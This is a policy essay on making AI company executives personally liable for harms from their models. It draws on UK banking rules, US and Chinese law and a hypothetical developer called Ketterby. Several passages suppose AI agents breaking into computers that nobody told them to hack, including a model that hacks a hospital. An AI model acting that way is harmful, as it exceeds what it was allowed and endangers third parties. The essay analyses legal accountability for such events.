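The doctrine became more controversial when judges used it to send people to prison. In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. Its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. The government accepted that its investigation hadn't shown they knew the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. The majority thought the DeCosters bore some blame. Their farms had repeatedly tested positive for salmonella, and the trial judge had found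 that the two men knew or should have known of the risk. The dissenting judge thought that prison required proof of a guilty mind.

The chief executive of an AI company couldn't claim the defence of powerlessness by arguing that nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, because he could have decided not to release it. A head of safety whom he had overruled might well succeed with that defence. The doctrine would therefore place liability on the person with the power to stop the release, even if the company had named someone else as responsible. It doesn't currently apply under the state AI laws, because their penalties are civil.

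### One release under different standards

In the Ketterby example, the chief executive allowed one more week of testing when the head of safety wanted three. Suppose the company's framework required a full set of hacking tests after the training on 10 March, and one week was too short for them. The model later breaks into a hospital's computers. Ketterby has broken its own framework, and the table shows whether its chief executive might be personally liable if a law applied each standard to his conduct.

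| Standard | He read the head of safety's warning and ignored it | He never opened the warning | He asked, and a trusted expert wrongly told him the tests were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to cause harm | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge of the breach | Liable | Not liable, unless he avoided it on purpose | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Liable if he saw the danger and the risk was unreasonable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
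| Neglect | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Failure to take reasonable steps | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Presumption of responsibility | Liable | Liable | Not liable if he can prove that he asked |
| Responsible corporate officer | Liable | Liable | Liable, because he could have delayed the release |

A standard based on knowledge or recklessness gives a chief executive a reason to avoid learning about problems. A standard based on neglect or failure to take reasonable steps removes that reason without punishing him for an expert's honest mistake. Under the responsible officer doctrine, he could be convicted even if he had asked the right question, so he would have to rely on the prosecutor's discretion to pursue more culpable people instead.

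These outcomes depend on Ketterby having broken a rule. The duty of responsibility applies only when the firm itself is in breach, and the state AI laws don't require a framework to be adequate. If Ketterby's framework had not required hacking tests, the firm's chief executive would not be liable under a similar duty attached to those laws, however little testing he had allowed.

### British guidance on managers and AI

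British regulators already apply the duty of responsibility to banks that use AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they have decided against creating a separate senior management function for AI and maintained that position in evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. At many banks, the head of operations will therefore have most of the responsibility for AI systems, while the chief risk officer oversees the risk controls. Managers who run lending or insurance claims also remain responsible for the AI tools in their own areas.

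This seems sensible, because a head of AI would give every other manager someone to blame. The post would be even less useful at a frontier developer, where nearly all the work involves AI.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators weren't doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers must have to avoid responsibility for harm. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the committee received evidence that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability may have discouraged some firms from using AI.

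The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a review by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, was published in July and considers a future in which AI systems carry out financial decisions themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that no respondent to the review wanted to change the SMCR's model of accountability. But Mills found that the model comes under strain when an AI system acts on its own and people only monitor it. It may be clear which manager is responsible, yet hard for that manager to exercise real control or prove that he did. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) adds that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make firms more confident about using advanced AI.

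The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026, ahead of the committee's deadline. The guidance is meant to help firms apply existing rules and consists of examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision of firms and its own AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability among the guidance's three main subjects. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance reveals little about what the regulator expects.

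The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for AI that acts on a user's behalf. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as a reminder that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA has also resisted the argument that managers shouldn't answer for AI they don't fully understand. It is less clear how much checking will satisfy the regulator.

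The law firm Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the difficulty with a manager who approves an AI tool for handling customers' cases. The tool did well in a pilot, but experts warned that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the safeguards are imperfect. It cuts the average case from a month to two days. In 95 per cent of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but in the other 5 per cent the tool fails badly. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager wasn't personally at fault for approving it, but considers the matter arguable.

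The duty covers continuing breaches as well as new ones, so a manager who reasonably approved the tool in January could still be liable by March if many complaints had come in and he had left it running. The same applies to a frontier developer that doesn't withdraw a model after learning that it is dangerous.

### Whether "reasonable" means anything yet

AI safety has no equivalent of the decades of rules, cases and professional habit from which a bank manager can learn what is reasonable. Two experienced heads of safety might disagree over whether the same model needs a week of tests or three months, and neither could show that the other was wrong. A tribunal judging the choice after a disaster would be tempted to favour three months. If it heeded the warning against hindsight, it might find almost any choice reasonable, and the duty would then achieve very little.

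Medical law partly answers how to judge fault when experts disagree. In the 1950s John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors were divided over whether to use one. In *Bolam* (1957) the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the hospital won. The House of Lords later added that judges can reject an expert opinion that has no logical basis. Under a similar rule, an AI executive wouldn't be negligent if a responsible group of safety researchers would have supported his choice. But many safety researchers work for the developers, so a regulator would need to find some who don't.

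The developer's own framework is a more definite standard. If Ketterby promised a test and its chief executive skipped it, a regulator can ask why he no longer thought the test necessary, without having to decide how much testing is ideal. But developers might respond by promising less. A regulator could discourage this by requiring a minimum set of tests, though that would bring back some of the disagreement about how much testing is enough.

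Comparing a developer with its rivals can show that its framework promises too little. If four of five frontier developers test for hacking ability after every round of further training, the fifth should have a good reason not to. SB 53 makes this comparison easier by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. But the whole industry may be careless, especially if its members are racing one another. An American court faced this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The crews would have heard weather warnings by radio, but most tug owners didn't supply radios. The court still held the owner liable, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

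Ignored warnings are usually the best evidence of fault, since they show what the executive could have known at the time. Park had a letter from the government about the rats. If a head of safety writes that a model can probably break into hospital computer systems, the chief executive should question her about it, even if the science of AI risk is immature. But a warning doesn't prove that he was wrong to proceed. If she objected to all twenty of the company's releases and was right about one, her objections gave him little help in telling which release to stop. A tribunal should therefore examine how he responded to the warning, including whether he asked for the evidence, got a second opinion or limited the release, and what reasons he gave.

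A regulator can also reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance and honouring it. The FCA won't take action over behaviour it considers to have been in line with its guidance at the time. An AI regulator that made the same promise would have to update its guidance often, perhaps after each major model release, or executives could avoid action by following guidance that no longer made sense.

An executive could follow a sensible framework, test as much as his rivals do, take every warning seriously and still release a model that kills people. Under the reasonable steps test, he would probably not be liable. Some of the victims' families would find that intolerable, but penalizing him personally would not make clear to other executives what they should do differently. The company could still have to pay for the harm.

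## Penalties, and who ends up paying them

Proving that an executive was at fault achieves little if the penalty doesn't affect him. A regulator may publicly censure him, fine him, make his employer withhold or recover his pay, or bar him from the industry. A criminal court may imprison him. His employer can offset some of these penalties by paying on his behalf, so their effect depends on the company's contracts as well as the law.

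### Censure, fines and prison

Public censure is the mildest sanction. The FCA can publish a statement of a person's misconduct instead of fining them, which is useful when they have no money. Publicity can hurt more than a fine, though the best evidence concerns companies. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied how share prices moved when British authorities announced penalties against firms. Firms that had harmed customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times as large as their fines, but investors hardly reacted when the victims were third parties. If employers react the same way, censure would damage an AI executive who misled customers more than one who endangered third parties.

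The FCA bases an individual's fine on income. It takes away any profit from the breach, adds a penalty of up to 40 per cent of what the person earned from the job while the breach lasted, and can raise the total if it seems too small to deter. People who settle early get a 30 per cent discount. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the same discount, which cut the fine for Carlos Abarca of TSB from £116,600 to £81,620.

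A flat penalty may ruin an engineer and barely affect a founder. Linking fines to income helps, but a founder's salary can be tiny. OpenAI's tax filing shows that it paid Sam Altman $76,001 in 2023, so a fine of 40 per cent of that would be about $30,000. A law for frontier developers should therefore count gains on a person's shares as income. Even that might not work for Altman, who held no direct stake in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025.

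Prison deters people who are too rich to notice a fine, and no employer can serve the sentence for them. But prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so courts will rarely impose prison for decisions that many people shaped. Long maximum sentences may add little deterrence. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on ordinary crime, found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A regulator that can reliably take a year's pay from an executive may therefore deter him more than a prosecutor who could in theory seek twenty years in prison.

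### Deferred pay at British banks

Before the financial crisis, a banker could collect a bonus for a profitable year and keep it even if the loans later went bad. The British pay code of 2010 made banks hold back at least 40 per cent of the bonuses of senior managers and other risk takers for three years or more. For bonuses above £500,000, the minimum was 60 per cent. From 2016, senior managers had to wait three years for the first instalment and seven for the last. In October 2025, regulators cut the wait for the last instalment to four years and for the first to one, partly to help British banks compete for staff.

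The bank can cancel some or all of a bonus while it still holds the money. The grounds include misbehaviour, a serious error and a major failure of risk management in the person's part of the bank. Banks have also been able to claw back bonuses awarded since 2015, originally for seven years, or ten for a senior manager under investigation. Cancelling a bonus is much easier than clawing one back, because the bank may have to sue for money that the banker has already spent or paid tax on.

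The tribunal that upheld Jes Staley's ban in 2025 also fined him £1.1 million. Barclays had already announced in 2023 that he would lose £17.8 million in bonuses and share awards, about sixteen times the fine.

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, tested whether the 2010 code made banks safer. They compared British banks before and after the code with companies it didn't cover, to help separate the code's effect from other causes. The banks' contribution to systemic risk, the danger that one bank's troubles will spread to others, fell relative to the comparison group. But more of the banks' chief executives left without being forced out, which suggests that some disliked the new terms.

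The study supports deferral, but regulators were also making banks hold more capital in those years. That would have reduced risk too, and even a careful comparison can't fully separate the two effects. The study also tested only the original three-year deferral, since the seven-year wait and the clawback rules came later.

A laboratory experiment avoids the first difficulty. In a Bank of England paper, *How Do Bonus Cap and Malus Affect Risk and Effort Choice?*, Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka (2018) had volunteers choose between investments under different bonus schemes. ("Malus" is the banking term for cancelling a bonus before paying it.) People who could lose their bonus took less risk than people with an ordinary one, but the difference shrank when the bonus depended on reaching a performance target or beating other participants. This is worrying for AI because frontier developers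 are racing one another. A researcher whose bonus depends on launching before a rival may take risks even if she could later lose the bonus.

### Unvested shares at a frontier developer

AI staff receive much of their pay in shares, which makes deferral fairly easy to arrange. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. These shares typically vest in instalments over about four years, and someone who leaves early loses those that haven't vested, so the company already has unvested shares it could cancel. But vesting schedules reward people for staying, and the company has less to cancel as the shares vest.

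Suppose Ketterby grants an evaluator $4 million in shares, of which $1 million vests each year. In the second year she fakes a test result, and Ketterby finds out at the end of the third. Only $1 million is still unvested. She owns the other $3 million and may have sold it, since large private developers sometimes let staff sell shares to investors.

Now suppose the law makes Ketterby lock half of each instalment for four more years, during which she can't sell those shares and Ketterby can cancel them for misconduct. At the end of the third year, Ketterby holds $1.5 million in locked shares as well as the unvested $1 million, so she could lose $2.5 million. If she had resigned a day earlier to join a rival, she would have given up the unvested shares anyway, but the $1.5 million would still be at risk. Deferral is therefore one of the few sanctions an employer can use against someone who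 has already left.

Locked shares can give the evaluator another reason to hurry, because an early launch that doubled Ketterby's share price would also double the value of her locked shares. Ketterby could instead convert the locked half into a fixed sum of money on the day it vests. The evaluator could still lose the money through misconduct but could not increase it by taking risks.

The rule would also need a decision-maker other than the chief executive. A company may be reluctant to punish a star researcher or too keen to punish a critic. A power to cancel shares for "misconduct" could silence staff much as OpenAI's old threat to employees' vested equity did. At Ketterby, the safety director on the board would decide, and could cancel shares only for a documented breach, never for reporting a danger. The employee could appeal to an outside tribunal.

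State employment law complicates clawback. California bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid, so a clawback statute there would need an explicit exception. Cancelling unvested shares is legally safer. In 2009 the California Supreme Court allowed Citigroup to keep the unvested shares of a broker who had resigned.

American securities rules wouldn't fill this gap. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to recover executwives' bonuses that depended on incorrect accounts, whether or not the executive was at fault. The rule doesn't cover shares that vest only with time, and it doesn't address safety.

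Rivals can also defeat deferral by compensating recruits for the deferred pay they lose. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A bonus that large would far outweigh a loss of $2.5 million. British banks used to compensate recruits for cancelled bonuses, but since 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority has required the new bank to reduce such a payment if the old employer finds that the recruit misbehaved. An AI rule would need the same provision, and it could work only if it covered all the major employers.

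### Indemnification and insurance

Delaware law lets a company reimburse an executive's legal costs, damages, settlements and fines if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that his conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case he must also have had no reasonable cause to think his conduct was unlawful. The shareholders, independent lawyers, or directors who aren't involved in the case can decide whether he meets this test. A conviction doesn't automatically mean he fails it.

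The test concerns the company's interests, not the public's, so an executive who sincerely thought an early launch would help Ketterby could pass it even though he had put strangers in danger. The company can also pay his lawyers during the case, as long as he promises to repay the money if he turns out not to qualify. If he wins, it must cover his costs. The main limit is that when shareholders sue him on the company's behalf, the company can't pay the damages for him, because it would be paying itself.

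Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of what remains. One part of a typical policy repays the company for what it has spent indemnifying its executives, and another pays the executives directly when the company can't or won't. Delaware allows a company to buy insurance for liabilities it couldn't indemnify. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court held, in a dispute about the food company Dole, that public policy doesn't forbid insurance even for fraud. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a final court ruling establishes it, so insurers pay for the defence and for many settlements. Some policies exclude fines, while others cover them where the law allows.

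In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids a financial firm to pay a penalty that the FCA has imposed on one of the firm's staff, and forbids insurers to cover it. Firms and insurers may still pay for lawyers, which is fair, since even an innocent person needs a defence.

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime likewise forbids a financial group to indemnify people, or buy them insurance, against the regime's penalties, with an exception for legal costs. The regime relies more on bans and pay rules than on fines, because the government dropped a plan to fine executives for breaching their own duties. Firms must defer at least 40 per cent of an accountable executive's variable pay for four years, unless the amount is small, and reduce that pay if the executive breaches those duties.

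The next table follows a $1 million fine on Ketterby's chief executive, who has also run up $300,000 in legal costs. It ignores tax.

| Arrangement | His share of the fine | His share of the legal costs | He finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity or insurance | $1 million | $300,000 | $1.3 million |
| Delaware indemnity; directors find that he acted in good faith | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Delaware indemnity; directors find bad faith, and he has no insurance | $1 million | $300,000, which he must return to the company | $1.3 million |
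| As above, but with a policy that covers both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| British ban on paying or insuring the fine | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Australian ban, if the fine is one the regime allows | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

If he owned a tenth of Ketterby, its payments on his behalf would also cost him up to $130,000 through his shares, which is still far below the intended penalty. With full reimbursement, the loss in the deterrence condition falls almost to zero, however large the fine.

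Ketterby could get round a simple ban by giving him a $1 million "retention bonus" the following year. A ban should therefore cover indirect payments, and the regulator should see his pay for several years after the fine. Paying him a higher salary from the start is less of a problem, because he receives that money whether or not he is careful and still loses $1 million if he isn't.

The United States already has some versions of the ban. Federal rules generally stop banks from reimbursing staff for penalties that banking regulators impose. When people settle with the SEC, they usually have to promise not to accept reimbursement or insurance money for the penalty. But nobody has extended a general ban to AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill voids contracts that make outsiders, such as a developer's customers, cover the developer's liability, but it wouldn't stop a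 developer from covering its own chief executive's liability.

### Chinese fines on responsible staff

China already fines individuals at technology companies. Its Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law penalise the company as well as the managers and other staff who are "directly responsible". That term refers to what a person did or supervised, so it can apply to a middle manager as easily as to the founder.

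Under the personal information law, responsible people face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in serious cases, and regulators can temporarily bar them from senior posts. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 set fines of 200,000 to 1 million yuan for people responsible for the most serious security failures, such as those that disable the main functions of critical infrastructure. The amendments also added an article on AI that supports research and calls for better risk monitoring, but it carries no personal penalty. An executive who released a dangerous model without breaching any network or data duty might face no fine under these laws.

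Regulators don't have to prove the person intended the breach. China's general law on administrative penalties lets people avoid a penalty if they can prove they were not at fault. This rule resembles the presumption Britain abandoned.

In the best-known case, China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in July 2022 for breaking all three laws. It also fined Didi's chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each, the legal maximum. That amount can't have mattered much to Cheng, as the founder of a company that size, and the possibility of losing his post would probably have worried him more.

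### Proposals in the United States and Spain

| Proposal | Who could be penalised | Conduct | Fault | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company | Violating or evading a ban on superintelligence or a pause on advanced AI | Not stated in the summary | Not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking by an agent | Knowledge for operators; negligence for developers | Not law |
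| Florida attorney general's proposal | Companies only | An AI product's participation in a crime | Not stated | Not law; next regular session in March 2027 |
| Spanish government's plan | Executives of online platforms | Failing to remove illegal or hateful content | Not stated | Announced as a plan in February 2026 |

The harshest penalty is in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

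The offence doesn't depend on harm, so prosecutors could act before a catastrophe, but its scope is a problem. The definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably come close. "Any person" would include an engineer who starts a training run on her manager's instructions, and she might not know whether the model will meet the definition. American courts usually require intent for a criminal attempt, which would give her some protection, but a bill with a 20-year sentence should state the fault standard itself.

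Sources disagree about whether the bill has been introduced. A 3 September release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming", while MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it that day. Either way, its sponsors will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to deal with hacking by AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits these cases badly. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the AI companies told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't consider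 charges under the present law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argued that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. That is reasonable as common sense, but knowing about a general risk isn't the same as knowing about a particular break-in.

The senators' AI Agent Accountability Act would amend that law. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack.

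The bill's test for developer liability is easier to meet than Hawley's description implies. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he spoke of making companies liable for "reckless design". But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and every frontier developer knows that its best models can hack. Nearly every case would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is as hard to judge as whether a manager took reasonable steps. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, would go further and hold developers strictly liable.

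葉 reports that Murphy wants the executives responsible for such agents to face punishment and possibly jail, but the two tests don't mention executives. A company's guilt doesn't automatically make its officers guilty, so a prosecutor would have to show that an executive was personally a "developer" or took part in the offence. The senators could settle this by copying the clause on managers in British workplace safety law. They announced the bill on 1 October, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced. If it has been introduced, it too will lapse in January.

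In September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that participates in a crime. The proposal, which covers only companies, includes fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and possibly a suspension of business in the state. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office didn't release full legislative language, so it isn't clear how much fault a prosecutor would have to prove. Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). His office is separately examining what executives knew about their chatbots' behaviour and how involved they were.

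Two better-known federal bills also penalize only companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order developers to shut down dangerous models and would penalize developers up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The GUARD Act would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots sexually exploit children or urge them to harm themselves. A Senate committee passed it unanimously in April, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

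Spain's plan targets executives directly, but mostly in social media rather than AI. In February 2026 its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said his government would change the law so that the heads of social media platforms could be criminally liable for failing to remove illegal or hateful content. He also proposed making it a crime to manipulate algorithms to spread illegal content. As he described it, the plan would not cover a frontier AI developer that runs no platform. It could cover Elon Musk, whose company owns both the social network X and the Grok models, but only because of X.

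### Whether companies or staff would leave

Moving its headquarters abroad doesn't help a company much if the law applies to everyone who sells in the market, because it would still have to give up its customers there to escape the law. Critics of strict AI rules often warn that companies will move. Several Republicans at Hawley's hearing worried about falling behind China, Roll Call reports. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and generally requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply if a resident of the state suffered the harm, or even if people in the state could use the model.

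Companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation, but they seldom abandon a rich market for long. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and restored access within a month. A small state with a severe law has less leverage than the EU or the whole United States, which is an argument for making such laws at the federal level.

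An individual abroad is harder to reach than a company, because there may be nothing to seize. Countries rarely collect one another's fines, and extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both places. The person can still risk arrest by traveling. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, lived in Dubai when French police arrested him at an airport near Paris in August 2024. A regulator could more simply require a company to name an executive who accepts its authority as a condition of market access. If the executive ignored a penalty, the regulator could suspend the company's sales until the company replaced him. The executive would have to be someone who makes the decisions about releases, not a local representative with no influence over them.

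Staff could move abroad to avoid personal liability, but whether that worked would depend on the country. China, the main rival American politicians mention, already fines responsible employees. Kleymenova and Tuna's finding about chief executives suggests a more ordinary risk, that good people will decline jobs that carry liability. At a frontier developer, the head of safety role would be the first to become harder to fill. Limiting penalties to real fault and paying for a proper legal defence should make it easier to fill.

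Regulators can't use market access to threaten a developer that sells nothing. A company could train a model abroad and use it only for its own research, while its agents break into other countries' computers over the internet, and the responsible executives might never travel. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed elsewhere. Controls on advanced chips may be the stronger of the two, since a developer that doesn't need foreign customers still needs computing power.

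## What happened after individuals were made answerable in other industries

British banks have worked under personal accountability rules for ten years, and other countries have tried harsher versions. Much of the evidence shows that companies changed their paperwork, such as by writing clearer job descriptions or keeping fuller records of decisions. There is far less evidence that they took fewer risks. A bank can map its managers' responsibilities well and still make bad loans, so legislatures considering AI should give the most weight to the evidence on risk.

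### British cases since 2016

The SMCR has produced few public penalties. By 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving a senior manager, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. The regime covered about 49,000 firms by then, but only about 1,400 of them had been covered before December 2019.

Later counts, which the consultancy Bovill obtained in the same way, don't quite agree. Financial Reporter's *FCA's SMCR investigations halve, despite extension to almost 50,000 firms* gives 54 investigations by November 2021, of which two had led to a penalty and 65 per cent were unresolved. Financial Reporter's later *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* gives 64 investigations and one enforcement action. The earlier count of two penalties may include one that the FCA had announced but not yet made final.

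The most detailed figures cover January 2022 to late 2024. In that time the FCA closed 28 cases against senior managers without formal action and two with a fine or public censure, and it banned nobody. It opened 12 cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in 2024. Of the 23 still open, seven were mainly about honesty and reputation, and only three were mainly about failings as a senior manager. HSF Kramer (2024) compares those 23 with the 336 investigations into individuals that the FCA had open in March 2024.

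Two penalties in 30 closed cases is about 7 per cent. The FCA took enforcement action in 42 per cent of all the cases it closed in 2024/25 and 56 per cent in 2025/26, including cases against firms, according to Linklaters (2026). The cases differ too much to compare strictly, but a manager who read these figures would not think punishment likely. An investigation is still unpleasant, since it can last for years and deter other employers from hiring the manager.

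The cases that ended in penalties provide little evidence about the SMCR's new features. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* records that in 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) together fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430. He had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a colleague. The fine was based on the rule that staff must act with due skill, care and diligence. His later ban, over the letter about Jeffrey Epstein, was based on the rules about integrity and openness with regulators. The fine on Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was based on the conduct rule about reasonable steps.

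The regulators based none of these penalties on the separate duty of responsibility. The approved persons regime that the SMCR replaced already had similar rules on integrity, skill, openness and reasonable steps, so the regulators could probably have brought all three cases under it. The cases were also slow. The PRA fined Abarca five years after TSB's failed migration, and a tribunal ruled on Staley's ban almost six years after Barclays sent the letter. A frontier developer would replace its models many times in that period.

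TSB paid £48.65 million over the migration, nearly 600 times Abarca's £81,620 fine. The personal fine could still matter because he couldn't pass it on to shareholders. But if the SMCR has made British banks safer, fines probably aren't the reason.

### The regulator's evaluation

The PRA prefers to use the regime before anything goes wrong, which the penalty figures don't capture. When PRA supervisors write to a bank about a problem, they increasingly ask which senior manager will fix it. About 70 per cent of the supervisors said in 2019 that the SMCR had helped them hold individuals to account, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

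The PRA's evaluation is the most thorough official study of the SMCR. The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, interviewed practitioners and reviewed its own data. Among those who replied, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour. Firms' examples included better handovers, clearer board responsibilities and better training in compliance and ethics.

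Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that only about 120 of some 1,500 firms answered. A bigger problem is that regulated firms were answering their regulator, which the PRA itself gives as a reason for caution. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, got more informative answers from bank employees. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. Some of this modest improvement may reflect the wider range of staff who took part by 2019.

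The PRA's administrative data are less favourable. A firm must notify the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts, or roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 posts. It received another 104 about certified staff. These low numbers seem more likely to reflect firms' reluctance to report than good behaviour, because firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's bonus. The two sets of figures cover different years, though, and a manager can lose a bonus over a risk failure without breaking a conduct rule.

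Those bonus cuts show firms holding people to account, but the PRA could not establish that the SMCR had made them larger or more frequent. The PRA's rules on bonuses predate the SMCR. The PRA considered its vetting an effective way to screen senior managers. In the year to September 2020, it received 1,360 applications for senior posts and formally rejected none, though firms withdrew 98. The PRA might have rejected some of those 98 candidates, so the lack of formal rejections doesn't prove that vetting was useless.

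The evaluation doesn't measure whether banks made safer loans or lost less money. *SMCR*, by the trade body UK Finance, reports a survey in which senior managers clearly understood how regulators could hold them to account. Some respondents complained that the regime had encouraged people to record decisions and actions instead of looking at the firm's culture as a whole. Neither finding shows whether banks' risks changed.

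There appears to be no independent study of whether the SMCR changed risk-taking by banks. One would be hard to design because every British bank came under the regime on the same day in March 2016, leaving no similar group of exempt British banks for comparison, and the vote to leave the European Union followed three months later. Investment firms joined almost four years after the banks, but they run different businesses. The closest research, on the earlier bonus code, tested deferred pay rather than named responsibilities.

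### Britain lightens the regime

In July 2025 the British government announced that it wanted to halve the burden of the SMCR. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) cites economic growth and removing unnecessary costs as the reasons, and promises to keep the regime's "overall effect to maintain high standards". The regulators, which have had a secondary duty to support growth and competitiveness since 2023, published their own proposals at the same time.

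The largest change is the plan to take staff certification out of the statute. The Treasury also wants fewer senior posts to need advance approval, and faster decisions on the rest. When someone in a senior post left suddenly, a bank could already use a stand-in for 12 weeks without approval, but approving a permanent successor could take about as long. The regulators proposed letting the stand-in stay on if the bank applied for approval within the 12 weeks.

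By late 2026 the reform was only partly complete. The FCA had changed the rules it could change itself, including how often firms must send in revised statements of responsibilities. The Treasury had settled its plans for changing the statute, but ending the statutory duty to certify staff requires legislation, so banks still had to certify them every year. The regime is also expanding, even as its requirements are being eased. Simmons & Simmons report consultations on bringing in appointed representatives, which sell financial products under another firm's authorisation, and on applying the fuller set of requirements to some cryptoasset firms.

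The reform fits the evidence fairly well. Firms value the clear division of responsibilities, and the Treasury is keeping it. The paperwork for certified staff is expensive, and the government's case rests on that cost. Nobody has shown whether a yearly certificate prevents misconduct. An AI regulator could avoid this gap in the evidence by deciding in advance what to measure.

### Bankers' marriages in New England

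Better evidence on risk comes from New England banks between 1867 and 1880, which Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied in *For Richer, for Poorer*. Shareholders in a national bank then faced double liability, so if the bank failed, they could lose their investment and have to pay in as much again. Managers usually held shares, so a failure could cost them part of their family's wealth.

How much a banker could lose depended on when he had married. Traditionally a wife's money largely became her husband's, and his creditors could take it. New state laws protected the wife's property in later marriages. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have equally rich wives and run similar banks, but one stood to lose much more because he had married before the law changed. The laws were not about banking, so bankers' behaviour is unlikely to have caused them.

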